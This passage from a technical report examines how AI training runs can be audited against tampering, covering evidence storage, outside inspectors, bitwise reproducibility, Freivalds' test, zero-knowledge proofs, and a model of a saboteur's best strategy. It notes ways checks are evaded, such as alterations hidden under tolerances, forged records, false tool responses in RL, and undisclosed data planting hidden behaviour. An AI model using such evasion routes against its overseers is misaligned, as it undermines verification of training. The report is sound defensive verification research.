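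Audits of single device-steps also need the values each GPU received from its neighbours, which take up far more space. Suppose a training step processes 100 million tokens and the model has 16 pipeline stages. At each of the 15 boundaries between stages, every token is passed forward as, say, 16,384 two-byte numbers, and a gradient of the same size comes back. That would come to about 98 TB per step, 20 times the size of a saved state, and 9.8 million TB over the whole run.

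With an immediate draw, the operator needs to hold only the latest step's values, about 10 GB per GPU, and can delete 99 per cent of them almost at once. Copying them out takes about 0.13 GB per second per GPU, a light load. If the engineers also split individual layers across GPUs, those GPUs exchange values within every layer, and the log grows further. The operator could avoid the log by recomputing the work of all the GPUs that share one copy of the model, which requires only the weights and the text, but it would then have to audit in larger units.

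The published systems store evidence for longer because the client or an outside verifier does the checking. For AFTUNE, Xia and colleagues report 179 to 304 GB of evidence per 2,048 training samples with a model of 14 billion weights. They also report a slowdown of 11 to 36 per cent across the evaluated models, but that range fits only the two language models. Jin and colleagues measured a slowdown of as much as 83 per cent for one image model with small blocks.

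The storage figures work out to between 87 MB per sample, for the largest blocks, and 148 MB. Ten million samples would therefore take 0.9 to 1.5 PB, for a model far smaller than the one in the example.

OVIG needs much less storage. For a run of one million steps, saving the state only every 2,000 steps cut the evidence from about 100 TB to 50 GB. However, the test trained only 25 million of the model's four billion weights and used an optimizer that stores no state. Training all the weights with Adam would multiply the storage by about 480, to about 24 TB. That is still modest for a run of a million steps, but such long intervals between saves weaken detection.

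SciCheck's models had at most 500,000 weights, and keeping every checkpoint took at most 3.8 GB, so storage wasn't a serious problem. Its figures for computing time don't carry over to large runs either. Re-executing ten segments took under 1.5 seconds, but the verifier also trained a full reference model, so the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as training the model once. The reference model is used for a statistical test of the gradients, but most of SciCheck's accuracy came from the re-execution. None of the statistical detectors SciCheck tested could separate fabricated runs from honest ones much better than chance.

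### Inspectors from outside

If the owner of the run is the suspect, every machine on the site may belong to the attacker, and β is 100 per cent for any checker the owner supplies. Inspectors need their own checkers, such as the small, jointly secured clusters that Baker and colleagues propose for re-running declared work. To look for undeclared work, inspectors would use sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing the site has done, and compare that with the declared total.

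Yonadav Shavit's earlier *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chip firmware occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show how it had produced those weights. The snapshots give the inspector a commitment that does not depend on the owner's logging software, but the inspector has to trust the firmware and know where the chips are.

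Cankaya and colleagues propose instead a device that would sit on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world and hash everything that passes. Inspectors could later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, which would go to a separate facility for checking. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would give each side its own copy of the signal, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The hashes would cover only what enters and leaves the site. To audit a single device-step, inspectors would also need the traffic between the chips inside the site, and Baker and colleagues list analysing that traffic as an unsolved problem.

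Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around most of the technical checks until research advances considerably. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready, although how well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A company worried about its own insiders could use both methods now, and neither requires an uncompromised machine.

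## Can a recomputed step be compared exactly with the original?

A recomputed step can be compared exactly with the original only if honest recomputation always gives the same bits, and ordinary training does not give the same bits every time. An operator who wants exact comparisons has to change how the run computes, which can slow down every step, including those nobody audits. The checker can then compare two hashes, and any difference points to a fault or tampering. Without exact reproducibility, the checker needs a tolerance, and some alterations may be small enough to pass.

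### Why the same step can give different bits

A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In bfloat16, only even numbers exist between 256 and 512. Adding 256, 0.75 and 0.75 in that format gives two different answers:

- (256 + 0.75) + 0.75: the first sum, 256.75, rounds to 256. Adding the second 0.75 gives 256 again.
- 256 + (0.75 + 0.75): the first sum is exactly 1.5. Adding it to 256 gives 257.5, which rounds to 258.

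GPUs do most of their adding in float32, where the differences are far smaller, but a training step contains an enormous number of sums. Four things can change their order or rounding:

- **Timing.** A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, explain that some kernels, often in the backward pass of attention, add each partial result as its thread finishes. The order can then change between two runs on the same chip.
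- **Kernel choice.** Software often has several kernels for the same operation and picks one according to the shape of the data, the hardware or a quick speed test.
- **Chip type.** GPU models differ in the number of their computing units and the size of their memory caches, so they divide the same sum differently. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, add that some chips compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding and others with two, and that some treat numbers very close to zero as zero. The same random seed can also produce different random numbers on different chips.
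- **Communication.** The library that combines gradients across GPUs chooses its order from the size of the message, the number of GPUs and the layout of the network.

Rhyner and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-weight model on an AMD chip and an Nvidia chip, with the same starting weights and data. With each vendor's own matrix kernels, the losses differed from the first step. Over 200 steps, the median gap was 0.75 per cent on web text and 1.19 per cent on computer code, and the largest gaps were 13 and 20 per cent. Lower-precision number formats make results differ more. Splitting a model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many predicted tokens in a 4-bit format as in bfloat16.

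### Exact replay on identical hardware

The simplest remedy is to recompute on the same type of chip, with the same software and the same division of work, and fix whatever could still vary. For example, vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a guide to repeatable training runs, lists settings that fix the attention kernel, the communication algorithm and the behaviour of the matrix library.

ByteDance's production training already works this way, and AEGIS's fingerprints depend on it. The company puts the overhead of exact repeatability at less than 0.01 per cent, which would add under 13 minutes to the example run. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, describes a system at ByteDance that uses this repeatability to find the first operation at which two runs differ. The system has diagnosed more than twenty production problems, including silent data corruption that other checks had missed.

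Other measurements are higher. Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of 2 per cent for Nvidia's Megatron Core, a widely used training library. That would add 1.8 days to the example run, or 432,000 GPU-hours, twice the compute that a 1 per cent audit uses for recomputation. Their own tests imply that PyTorch's deterministic mode made training steps at least a third longer in one set-up.

Much of this spread comes from differences between kernels. According to *DASH* (2026), a study of deterministic attention, fixing the order of additions usually slows matrix multiplication, normalisation and the forward pass of attention only slightly. In large batches, the GPU can stay busy without splitting individual sums. A stricter requirement is that the result also stay the same whatever the batch size, which *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports reduces matrix-multiplication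 throughput by about 20 per cent.

Even on identical hardware, an exact match is guaranteed only under narrow conditions. PyTorch's guarantee covers only a single release on a single platform. Xia and colleagues replayed stretches of fine-tuning bit for bit with models of 7 to 14 billion weights, but on the same type of accelerator with the same software stack. The most independent checkers are the best protected from an attacker, but they are also the least likely to reproduce the original bits, because even a separate software build may select different kernels.

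### Recording how values were rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make two different GPUs produce matching results. Both GPUs compute in float64, which has about twice as many digits as float32, and round to float32 after each layer. Their float64 results differ only in the last digits, so rounding removes nearly all of the differences.

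Rounding can fail to make the two results match when a value lies almost exactly between two representable numbers. Suppose values are rounded to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, they round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But if the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both already round to 2, and an auditor who copied "down" would get 1. So the trainer records a direction only when a value is close enough to the midpoint.

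This method gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The record took up 91 to 105 MB per step for the image model and 18 to 22 MB for GPT-2, even though the auditor needed only about 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions per step.

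Storage would be a serious problem in a large run. In the GPT-2 test, which used 512 tokens per step, the record took about 39 KB per token. At that rate, a step of 100 million tokens would produce almost 4 TB, and a larger model would produce far more because it has more and wider layers. The team tested only single GPUs and left distributed training to future work.

Because the auditor follows the trainer's record, a dishonest trainer has a little freedom to choose the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is very limited, because the trainer must use the agreed data and settings and can choose only among results that differ in a few roundings. They still list the effect of a manipulated record as an open question.

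### Fixing the order on every chip

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for the record by making every GPU add in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum. The paper's library, RepOps, lets the GPU work on different entries in any order but adds the terms of each entry one after another.

On large matrices this took about 35 per cent longer than the standard method on one GPU model and 60 to 70 per cent longer on another. Training a version of Llama with one billion weights took 67 per cent longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374 per cent longer on the older T4. The version tested worked only in float32 and on a single GPU.

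Donaghy and colleagues, from the same company, Gensyn, extended the method to a whole cluster and trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 GPUs. Anyone can repeat any step of its training on a single machine, including an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and check it against a published hash. The machine does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn and combines the gradients in the original order. This required three further changes:

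1. One fixed stream of text defines the data, so the order doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work.
2. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so every chip draws the same ones.
3. The GPUs combine their gradients in a fixed pattern. On six servers, one such exchange took 2.8 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for Nvidia's standard library.

The run was 5.2 times slower than ordinary PyTorch on six servers and 6.8 times slower on one. The team used 8-bit arithmetic because the 16-bit version was even slower. These figures exclude hashing the training state, which took another six seconds per step, though the team hopes to remove most of that by hashing on the GPU. At 5.2 times the normal duration, the example run would last 468 days, compared with 270 for computing everything three times.

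### Sums that need no rounding

The order of additions affects the result only when a sum needs rounding. Rhyner and colleagues apply this to training in MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Numbers in this format have so few digits that float32 can often hold the sum of their products exactly, and then the result is the same in any order and on any chip. On web text, this was true of 99.2 per cent of the matrix results the team measured.

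CertiSum uses little compute to check whether a sum is certain to fit. If it is, the system keeps the fast result. Otherwise, it recomputes the sum with a slower exact method. For some operations, such as attention, the check would rarely succeed, so the system goes straight to the exact method. GPUs also exchange exact partial sums and round only at the end, so the result stays the same when the number of GPUs changes.

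In a 200-step test with a model of eight billion weights, the AMD and Nvidia chips produced identical weights and optimizer records. On larger inputs, the exact version took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer per step than the same 4-bit training without exactness. It was still at least as fast as ordinary bfloat16 training, because the 4-bit arithmetic saved at least as much time as exactness added. The overhead depends on the data, and steps on code took 16 to 22 per cent longer than steps on web text. The tests used at most four GPUs.

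The table applies the measured slowdowns to the example run. These are extrapolations from much smaller tests.

| Method | Where results match exactly | Slowdown of training | Length of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, as listed by Rhyner and colleagues | Same chips, same layout | 2% | 92 days |
| Recorded roundings (Srivastava and colleagues) | Three Nvidia GPU types | 20–40% | 108–126 days |
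| Fixed order on an A100 (Arun and colleagues) | Different GPU types, one GPU at a time | 67% | 150 days |
| Fixed order on a cluster (Donaghy and colleagues) | GPUs, processors and Apple chips, any number | 420–580% | 468–612 days |
| Exact sums (Rhyner and colleagues) | AMD and Nvidia, different layouts | 12–61% | 101–144 days |

These slowdowns don't include the time spent on audits. An operator who audits 1 per cent of steps recomputes only those steps, but the original run has to use the reproducible method throughout. Checking on a second manufacturer's chips could therefore add weeks to a run even if the recomputation takes less than a day.

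Exact results also make disagreements easy to settle. In Verde, two providers who report different final weights compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first step where their results differ. They then compare hashes within that step to find the first operation that differs, and a referee recomputes only that operation. To find the operation, each provider repeats less than 6 per cent of the training with 20 checkpoints at each level, or less than 1.1 per cent with 100. An operator could use the same method when a checker reports a mismatch that may be false.

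### What a tolerance lets through

An operator who cannot reproduce a step exactly has to accept a tolerance, and any alteration smaller than the tolerance passes every check. The chance *d* that recomputation exposes such an alteration is zero, so the detection rate *qd* is zero at any audit rate. Even recomputing all 100,000 steps of the example run would not expose it.

Auditing more steps can force the operator to widen the tolerance to limit false alarms. Suppose differences between honest results follow a normal distribution and the operator sets the tolerance at five standard deviations. Auditing 1 per cent of the example run's billion device-steps would cause about six false alarms, and recomputing all of them would cause about 570. Reducing that to six or fewer would require a tolerance close to six standard deviations.

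Small alterations can also add up over thousands of steps, whereas honest rounding differences partly cancel.

The operator can keep the tolerance tight by comparing short pieces of work. If the checker starts from the committed weights and honestly repeats one step, the results differ only by what arises in that step. Over more steps, the differences compound. When Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of GPUs partway through ordinary 4-bit training, the loss drifted from that of an uninterrupted run by as much as 4.2 per cent within 160 steps. A tolerance wide enough to allow that drift would also allow many other discrepancies.

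Software tests have the same problem. Engineers normally check that a new kernel's results are close to those of a trusted one, rather than identical, because the two add numbers in different orders. Rhyner and colleagues warn that such tests could accept many incorrect kernels.

Early schemes for checking training ran into this limit. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer keeps checkpoints from the run. A verifier retrains the segments in which the weights moved most and accepts the record if the new weights are close enough to the saved ones. Each GPT-2 checkpoint takes 2.78 GB of storage, about 140 times as much as the rounding record for one step. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies showing that a dishonest trainer can forge proof-of-learning records.

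Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud added another kind of evidence in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model temporarily fits the data it has just seen better than other data, so a verifier can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the trainer declared. The verifier then retrains only a few segments, which took as little as 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. Srivastava and colleagues write that this method resists several known attacks on proof-of-learning, but that it works only for supervised learning and that the temporary fit may not always appear. Donaghy and colleagues object that such statistical evidence could miss a small amount of undisclosed data, which can be enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model.

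### Reinforcement learning and live tools

Pre-training uses a fixed body of text, so the operator can save the inputs of each step in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. It writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the trainer changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A separate inference engine usually generates the answers, with its own kernels and division of work among GPUs.

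Repeating the generation is difficult because an inference engine processes many requests together. The main finding of Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, is that the number of requests in a batch varies with the load, and this changes the results. Making each run repeatable doesn't solve the problem. Rhyner and colleagues put 32 questions to a model in PyTorch's deterministic mode, first one at a time and then in batches of four. Three answers changed, and seven changed when they also spread the model over four GPUs. CertiSum gave the same 32 answers each time.

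Engineers can make generation deterministic too, but this slows it down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's version. *Miles v0.1* (2026), on a reinforcement-learning system, reports that the inference engine and the trainer can agree bit for bit if both use the same attention kernel and fixed settings for matrix operations and communication. In its test, a model with four billion weights learned as well as before, but generating the answers took longer. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training stack of DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end.

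Live tools are harder. A model that learns to use a search engine or a remote server gets answers that may be different an hour later, and no choice of kernel will bring the old ones back. To make such training replayable, the operator has to record what happened as it happened:

- the version of the weights that wrote each answer, with the random seed and settings;
- every token of the answer and the probability the inference engine gave it;
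- every response from a tool, including errors and time-outs, in the order the model received them;
- every score, and the version and output of any model that did the scoring;
- which answers went into which training step, and in what order.

With these records, the checker can repeat the weight update just as in pre-training. A trillion recorded tokens take 8 TB, at eight bytes for each token and its probability, which is less than two saved states of the example model. The checker can also run the model once over a recorded answer and use the recorded seed to confirm that the model would have chosen each token. If the inference engine is not bitwise reproducible, this check needs a tolerance, which gives an attacker some room to change what the model wrote, even though the checker can verify the later weight update exactly.

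Tool responses remain the weakest part of the record. The operator can rerun a program from a saved copy of its environment, but a search result from last month exists only in the log. A commitment made when the response arrived prevents later changes to it, but cannot show that the response was genuine. An attacker who controls the machine that fetches the results can therefore feed false ones into training, and the replay will match exactly.

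## Can a short randomised test or a cryptographic proof replace recomputation?

Neither a short randomised test nor a cryptographic proof can yet replace recomputation in a large training run. A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 can check a matrix multiplication with a tiny fraction of the arithmetic needed to recompute it, but it works poorly with rounded arithmetic. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the operator's need to trust the machine that does the checking, but they take far more work than the original calculation and are so slow that an operator could produce very few of them.

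### Freivalds' test

Suppose a device claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. The checker picks a random vector *r*, a list of zeros and ones with each value equally likely, and compares two results:

1. It multiplies B by *r* and then multiplies A by the answer, which gives A(B*r*).
2. It multiplies C by *r*, which gives C*r*.

If C is correct, A(B*r*) always equals C*r*. In the checksum example, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With *r* = (1, 0), B*r* is (5, 7), and both A(B*r*) and C*r* are (19, 43).

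Now suppose the device reports the second row of C as (44, 49). Only four vectors are possible:

| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* with the wrong row | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 44) | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 49) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 93) | No |

In exact arithmetic, a wrong C has at most a one-half chance of passing, however large the matrices are. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column *j*. The test can pass only if the row containing that entry, multiplied by *r*, gives zero. Once the other entries of *r* are fixed, at most one of the two possible values of *r*ⱼ makes that product zero.

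Each additional random vector halves the chance that a wrong product passes, so twenty vectors bring it below one in a million. Drawing the vectors' entries from a larger set of numbers lowers the chance even faster. *Maverick* (2026), on checking language-model inference, gives the bound for a finite field, a number system with a limited set of values in which all arithmetic is exact. The chance with one vector is at most one divided by the number of values, so with two billion values, one vector is enough for almost any purpose.

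For each random vector, the test needs three matrix-vector multiplications. For *n* × *n* matrices that is 3*n*² ordinary multiplications, compared with *n*³ for the full product. When *n* = 4,096, the test takes 0.07 per cent of the work with one vector and about 1.5 per cent with twenty. By this count, an operator could test every matrix multiplication in the run with twenty vectors for slightly more compute than a 1 per cent audit. An attacker who altered a single product would have less than a one in a million chance of going undetected, compared with 99 per cent under the audit. *Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (2021) describes a scheme that uses the test to check the results of individual workers, some of whom may be malicious.

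### Why the vector has to be secret

The row checksum from the earlier example is Freivalds' test with *r* fixed at all ones, as in the last line of the table. That is good enough for accidental faults, but an adversary knows the vector in advance and can choose a wrong matrix that passes. Repeating the test with the same vector will not catch it.

The one-half bound therefore holds only if the device fixes C before anyone draws *r* and cannot change C after seeing *r*. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a checker that freezes the claimed C, draws secret vectors inside a protected part of the processor, and uses only the frozen copy afterwards.

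*Slalom* (2018), a system for running neural networks on an untrusted processor, saves work by reusing the secret vectors it checks results with. Using the same vector for a hundred checks makes it at most a hundred times more likely that a wrong result goes undetected. Slalom can also do part of the check in advance, because the weights of a finished model never change. In training the weights change after every step, so values computed from them in advance would be useless one step later.

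### Rounding and other limits

A(B*r*) and C*r* involve different sums in a different order, so rounding usually makes their last digits differ even when C is right. An exact comparison would therefore reject correct work, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

The checker needs a tolerance here too. In the earlier example of a bfloat16 row with 4,096 entries, rounding alone typically shifted the all-ones checksum by about 37. A random vector picks about half of the entries, which lowers the noise to about 26, but that is still enough to hide an error of 10 in one entry. Drawing more vectors doesn't reduce the rounding noise. AEGIS avoids most of it by reading the float32 values inside the GPU, but an outside checker would get those values only if the device sent them.

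Converting the numbers to exact integers is possible in principle, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would multiply the work for each operation in the proof system they use by about 121. The checker would also still have to verify how the GPU rounded the result. Training in 8-bit integers with 32-bit sums would remove the problem, but they know of no frontier model pre-trained entirely that way. The 4-bit format that Rhyner and colleagues tested may be more promising, because the test should need no tolerance wherever float32 holds the sums exactly.

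The test also covers only matrix multiplications, so the checker has to recompute activation functions, normalisation and the optimizer's update. Fast attention software never writes the attention scores to the GPU's main memory, which leaves no intermediate matrix to test.

The saving also depends on the shape of the matrices. Multiplying an *m* × *d* matrix by a *d* × *n* one takes *mdn* multiplications, and the test takes 1/*m* + 1/*d* + 1/*n* of that number. For 2,048 tokens and a 16,384-wide square matrix of weights, the fraction is 0.06 per cent. For a single token it is over 100 per cent, so the test saves nothing when a model generates text one token at a time, unless the checker groups many tokens together.

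As with AEGIS's checksums, the test's overhead in practice is well above an estimate based on operation count. The test spends most of its time fetching data from memory because it uses each number only once, whereas a full matrix multiplication uses each number thousands of times.

An independent checker using Freivalds' test also has to receive the matrices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count six arrays per layer that a verifier would want hashed, and for a model the size of Llama 3 405B these take up about 35 GB per 2,048 tokens. At 100 million tokens per step, the example run would produce 1.7 PB of them every step, 17 times the traffic between pipeline stages that a checker needs to recompute device-steps. A checker that recomputes does more arithmetic but regenerates these values itself. Freivalds' test therefore suits a small trusted processor next to the GPU, with fast access to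 its data, better than a remote pool of checkers.

### What a zero-knowledge proof adds

A zero-knowledge proof is a short file that shows a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. The machine that did the work, called the prover, creates the file, and anyone can check it in seconds. It works roughly as follows:

1. The prover writes the calculation as equations over a finite field and commits to every value in it, including the weights, the intermediate results and the gradients.
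2. It receives random challenges, which it could not have known when it made the commitments. To save a conversation with the verifier, most systems derive the challenges from a hash of everything committed so far.
3. For matrix multiplications, a procedure called sumcheck uses the challenges to reduce an enormous sum to a claim about one random point.
4. For functions such as softmax, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

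As in Freivalds' test, security depends mostly on randomness generated after the commitment. The difference for the operator is that the prover can be completely untrustworthy, because a compromised GPU cannot, for practical purposes, produce a valid proof of a wrong result. Checking the proof takes so little compute that the operator can do it on several unrelated machines, so the compromised share β hardly matters.

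The operator still has to trust the proof software. Zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs) run a program and prove that they ran it correctly. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that no zkVM has been fully formally verified, and that most of the specialised circuits zkVMs use to speed up common operations are also unverified. If the equations behind a proof leave out a necessary condition, a proof of an incorrect result could pass.

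### How long does a proof take?

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved individual steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which keeps the original model fixed and trains only small added matrices. Using one A100 GPU and a single training example, the system, later renamed VeriLoRA, took 122 seconds to prove one step for a model with three billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. Creating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verifying a proof took less than four seconds.

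Xia and colleagues put the time to prove a step at about a thousand times the time to run it. When they ran the software themselves on a model with seven billion weights, proving took 38 seconds with 64 tokens (5,000 times as long as ordinary training) and 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens (11,100 times as long).

Pre-training would be harder still to prove because it changes all the weights at every step, whereas in LoRA the prover can commit to the fixed weights once and reuse the commitment. The proof also covers a fixed-point version of the calculation, and the GPU's floating-point result will differ slightly from it. An operator using such a proof to check ordinary training would therefore again need a tolerance.

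Other published figures are hard to compare. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues list the size of its model as unreported. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) quotes 882 seconds per training iteration for an earlier system, Kaizen, on the image-recognition network VGG-11.

The proof in *zkLLMPoT* certifies that a finished model reaches a stated score on inputs the auditor picks, not that the training steps were run correctly, and the compute it needs doesn't depend on the length of training. For a model with 13 billion weights, the operations it covered took 131 seconds to prove. That is short enough to be practical, but a tampered model that behaves normally on the auditor's inputs would pass, so the proof can't replace checks on how the weights were produced.

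### What sampled proofs buy

An operator could prove only a random sample of the work. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that generate proofs for randomly chosen training iterations. If proving takes *S* times as long as training and the operator sets aside a fraction *b* of the run's compute, it can prove a fraction *b*/*S* of the work.

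With a 1 per cent budget and a thousandfold slowdown, that is one step in 100,000, or a single step of the example run. Recomputation covers one in 100 for the same money. Proving individual device-steps spreads the budget better, and the table uses them:

| Method | Share checked with a 1% budget | Device-steps checked in the example run | Altered device-steps for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
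| Recomputation | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 299 |
| Proof, 1,000 times slower | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | about 300,000 |
| Proof, 10,000 times slower | 1 in a million | 1,000 | about 3 million |

An attacker who altered 300,000 of the run's billion device-steps would have changed 0.03 per cent of the training. That may be tolerable if the worry is a provider skipping a large part of the work, but a saboteur might need to alter far less.

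Proofs catch more than recomputation only when the attacker controls nearly every checker. A recomputation audit catches each altered device-step with probability *q*(1 − β), where *q* is 1 per cent here and β is the share of checkers the attacker controls. At a thousandfold slowdown, the same compute would let proofs cover only 0.001 per cent of device-steps, so they catch more only if β exceeds 99.9 per cent. That could happen in an inspection of a hostile site where no machine is trusted by both sides, but it is rare for a company guarding its own run, which can set up a small pool of separate checkers.

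Proofs might still be useful for settling disputes, as in Verde, where a referee recomputes the one operation on which two providers disagree. Proving that operation was done correctly would remove the need to trust the referee, and even a ten-thousandfold slowdown would be acceptable for a single operation.

### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs could work for frontier pre-training with an overhead of 2 to 10 per cent, and that a prototype is about 36 months away. They cite Baker and colleagues' estimate that proving training would take about 500,000 times the compute of the training itself. Their proposal avoids most of this by proving only a small sample of the computation. The trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model before training. During the run, the GPUs hash six arrays per layer at every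 step, and devices on the network cables hash the traffic between servers. When an auditor challenges a step, the trainer reruns it and proves that randomly chosen entries are correct, using circuits that reproduce the GPU's bfloat16 and float32 arithmetic.

For each matrix product, the auditor would sample 4,605 entries. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the probability that the sample misses all of them is at most about 10⁻²⁰. If only one entry is wrong in a product with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, the sample would include it about once in 7,300 attempts, whereas a Freivalds test in exact arithmetic would detect the error at least half the time.

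The estimates rest on very uneven evidence:

| Part of the proposal | Estimated cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with seven billion weights and eight GPUs |
| Hashing on the GPUs | 0.5–1.5% | Target for improved software; a simpler version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| About 10,600 proofs during the run | 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Calculated from assumed proving speeds |

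The largest overhead comes from making the computation repeatable, which an ordinary audit with exact comparisons also requires. The measured overhead grew with the length of the training sequences, from 1.6 per cent at 2,048 tokens to 8.2 per cent at 8,192. It could be higher for models whose layers are split across GPUs within a server, because the settings that make communication between those GPUs repeatable cut its bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent.

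Only ten of the 10,600 proofs would cover a full step, so the chance that one of them covers a particular altered step would be one in 10,000. The others would check single operations or a few layers. Each full-step proof would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, and the calculation assumes a batch of only 2,048 tokens. On the example run's figures, training on that many tokens takes about 16 GPU-seconds, so the proof would use over a million times as much GPU time. The total overhead is low because so few proofs would be run.

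Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full language model's backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic, even for a model with one million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this proof the riskiest step in their plan and say they would have to redesign the protocol if they hit a fundamental obstacle there. They also list 12 other open problems, including matching the bytes on the network cables to the numbers the trainer committed to. Their design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres.

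## How much auditing is worth paying for?

Under a simple model of the example run, the best audit rate is about 1 per cent if the operator is sure that someone will try to tamper, and about 0.1 per cent if the chance is one in a hundred. The model trades off the compute that audits use against the training progress that undetected tampering destroys. It suits attacks that do harm gradually, over many steps. If one altered step is enough for the attacker's purpose, random audits give little protection at any practical rate, and the operator has to check the most exposed parts of the computation every time.

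### How much damage does one wrong step do?

The most useful public figure comes from Altenbernd and colleagues, who trained their models for 10,000 steps and injected a fault about once every 100 steps. Each fault lasted one to five steps. By the end, the models were only as good as fault-free ones had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Each fault therefore set training back by an average of 30 to 40 steps, or roughly 10 to 13 steps for each corrupted step.

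In their shorter tests on the smallest model, the increase in loss was roughly proportional to the number of faulty steps. After 1,000 steps, the fault-free loss was 4.30. Faults in one step out of 100 raised it to 4.33, faults in one out of ten to 4.77, and faults in every step to 7.38. Each faulty step therefore added 0.003 to 0.005 on average. A single one-step fault made no measurable difference, but an increase of 0.003 would have been too small to distinguish from the variation between fault-free runs.

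Real defective machines did less visible harm. The worst gradient error that Ma and colleagues measured was 5.1 per cent of the size of the correct gradient. Some machines made errors far more often than others, but on most machines the weights drifted from the correct ones at similar speeds. The team concluded that an error mainly moves training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss around that path determines how fast the weights then drift from the correct ones.

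The timing of errors mattered more. In the fine-tuning task where one model ended with zero accuracy, two other machines also produced loss spikes, but those spikes came earlier and the models recovered. Errors during warm-up, the opening phase in which the operator gradually raises the learning rate, can also derail a run that would survive them later.

The loss can also understate how much faults change a model. When *TrainSDC* injected faults of ten wrong values each into a Llama model, the final loss rose by only 0.017, but the model's most likely next token differed from the fault-free model's about 6 per cent of the time.

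A careful attacker could do much more damage per step than these random errors, or less if he had to avoid alarms. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this damage for a run on thousands of GPUs. The calculations below assume that each tampered step sets training back by *d* = 35 steps, the middle of the range that Altenbernd and colleagues found per fault. Their faults lasted three steps on average, so this is about three times the damage they measured per corrupted step, which leaves some allowance for a careful attacker.

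### The attacker's best reply

An attacker who tampers with *k* steps escapes with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Suppose that the operator undoes all the damage if the audits catch him. The damage that survives is then, on average,

*k* · *d* · (1 − *q*)ᵏ

Each extra step he tampers with adds damage but lowers his chance of escape. The average surviving damage is largest when he tampers with about 1/*q* steps. He then escapes about 37 per cent of the time (1/*e*, where *e* ≈ 2.718), and the average surviving damage is *d*/(*eq*). The table applies this to the example run, with all amounts in training steps.

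| Audit rate | Steps recomputed in audits | Steps he tampers with | Damage if he escapes | Average surviving damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 35,000 | 12,900 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 3,500 | 1,300 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 50 | 1,750 | 640 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 20 | 700 | 250 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 10 | 350 | 120 |

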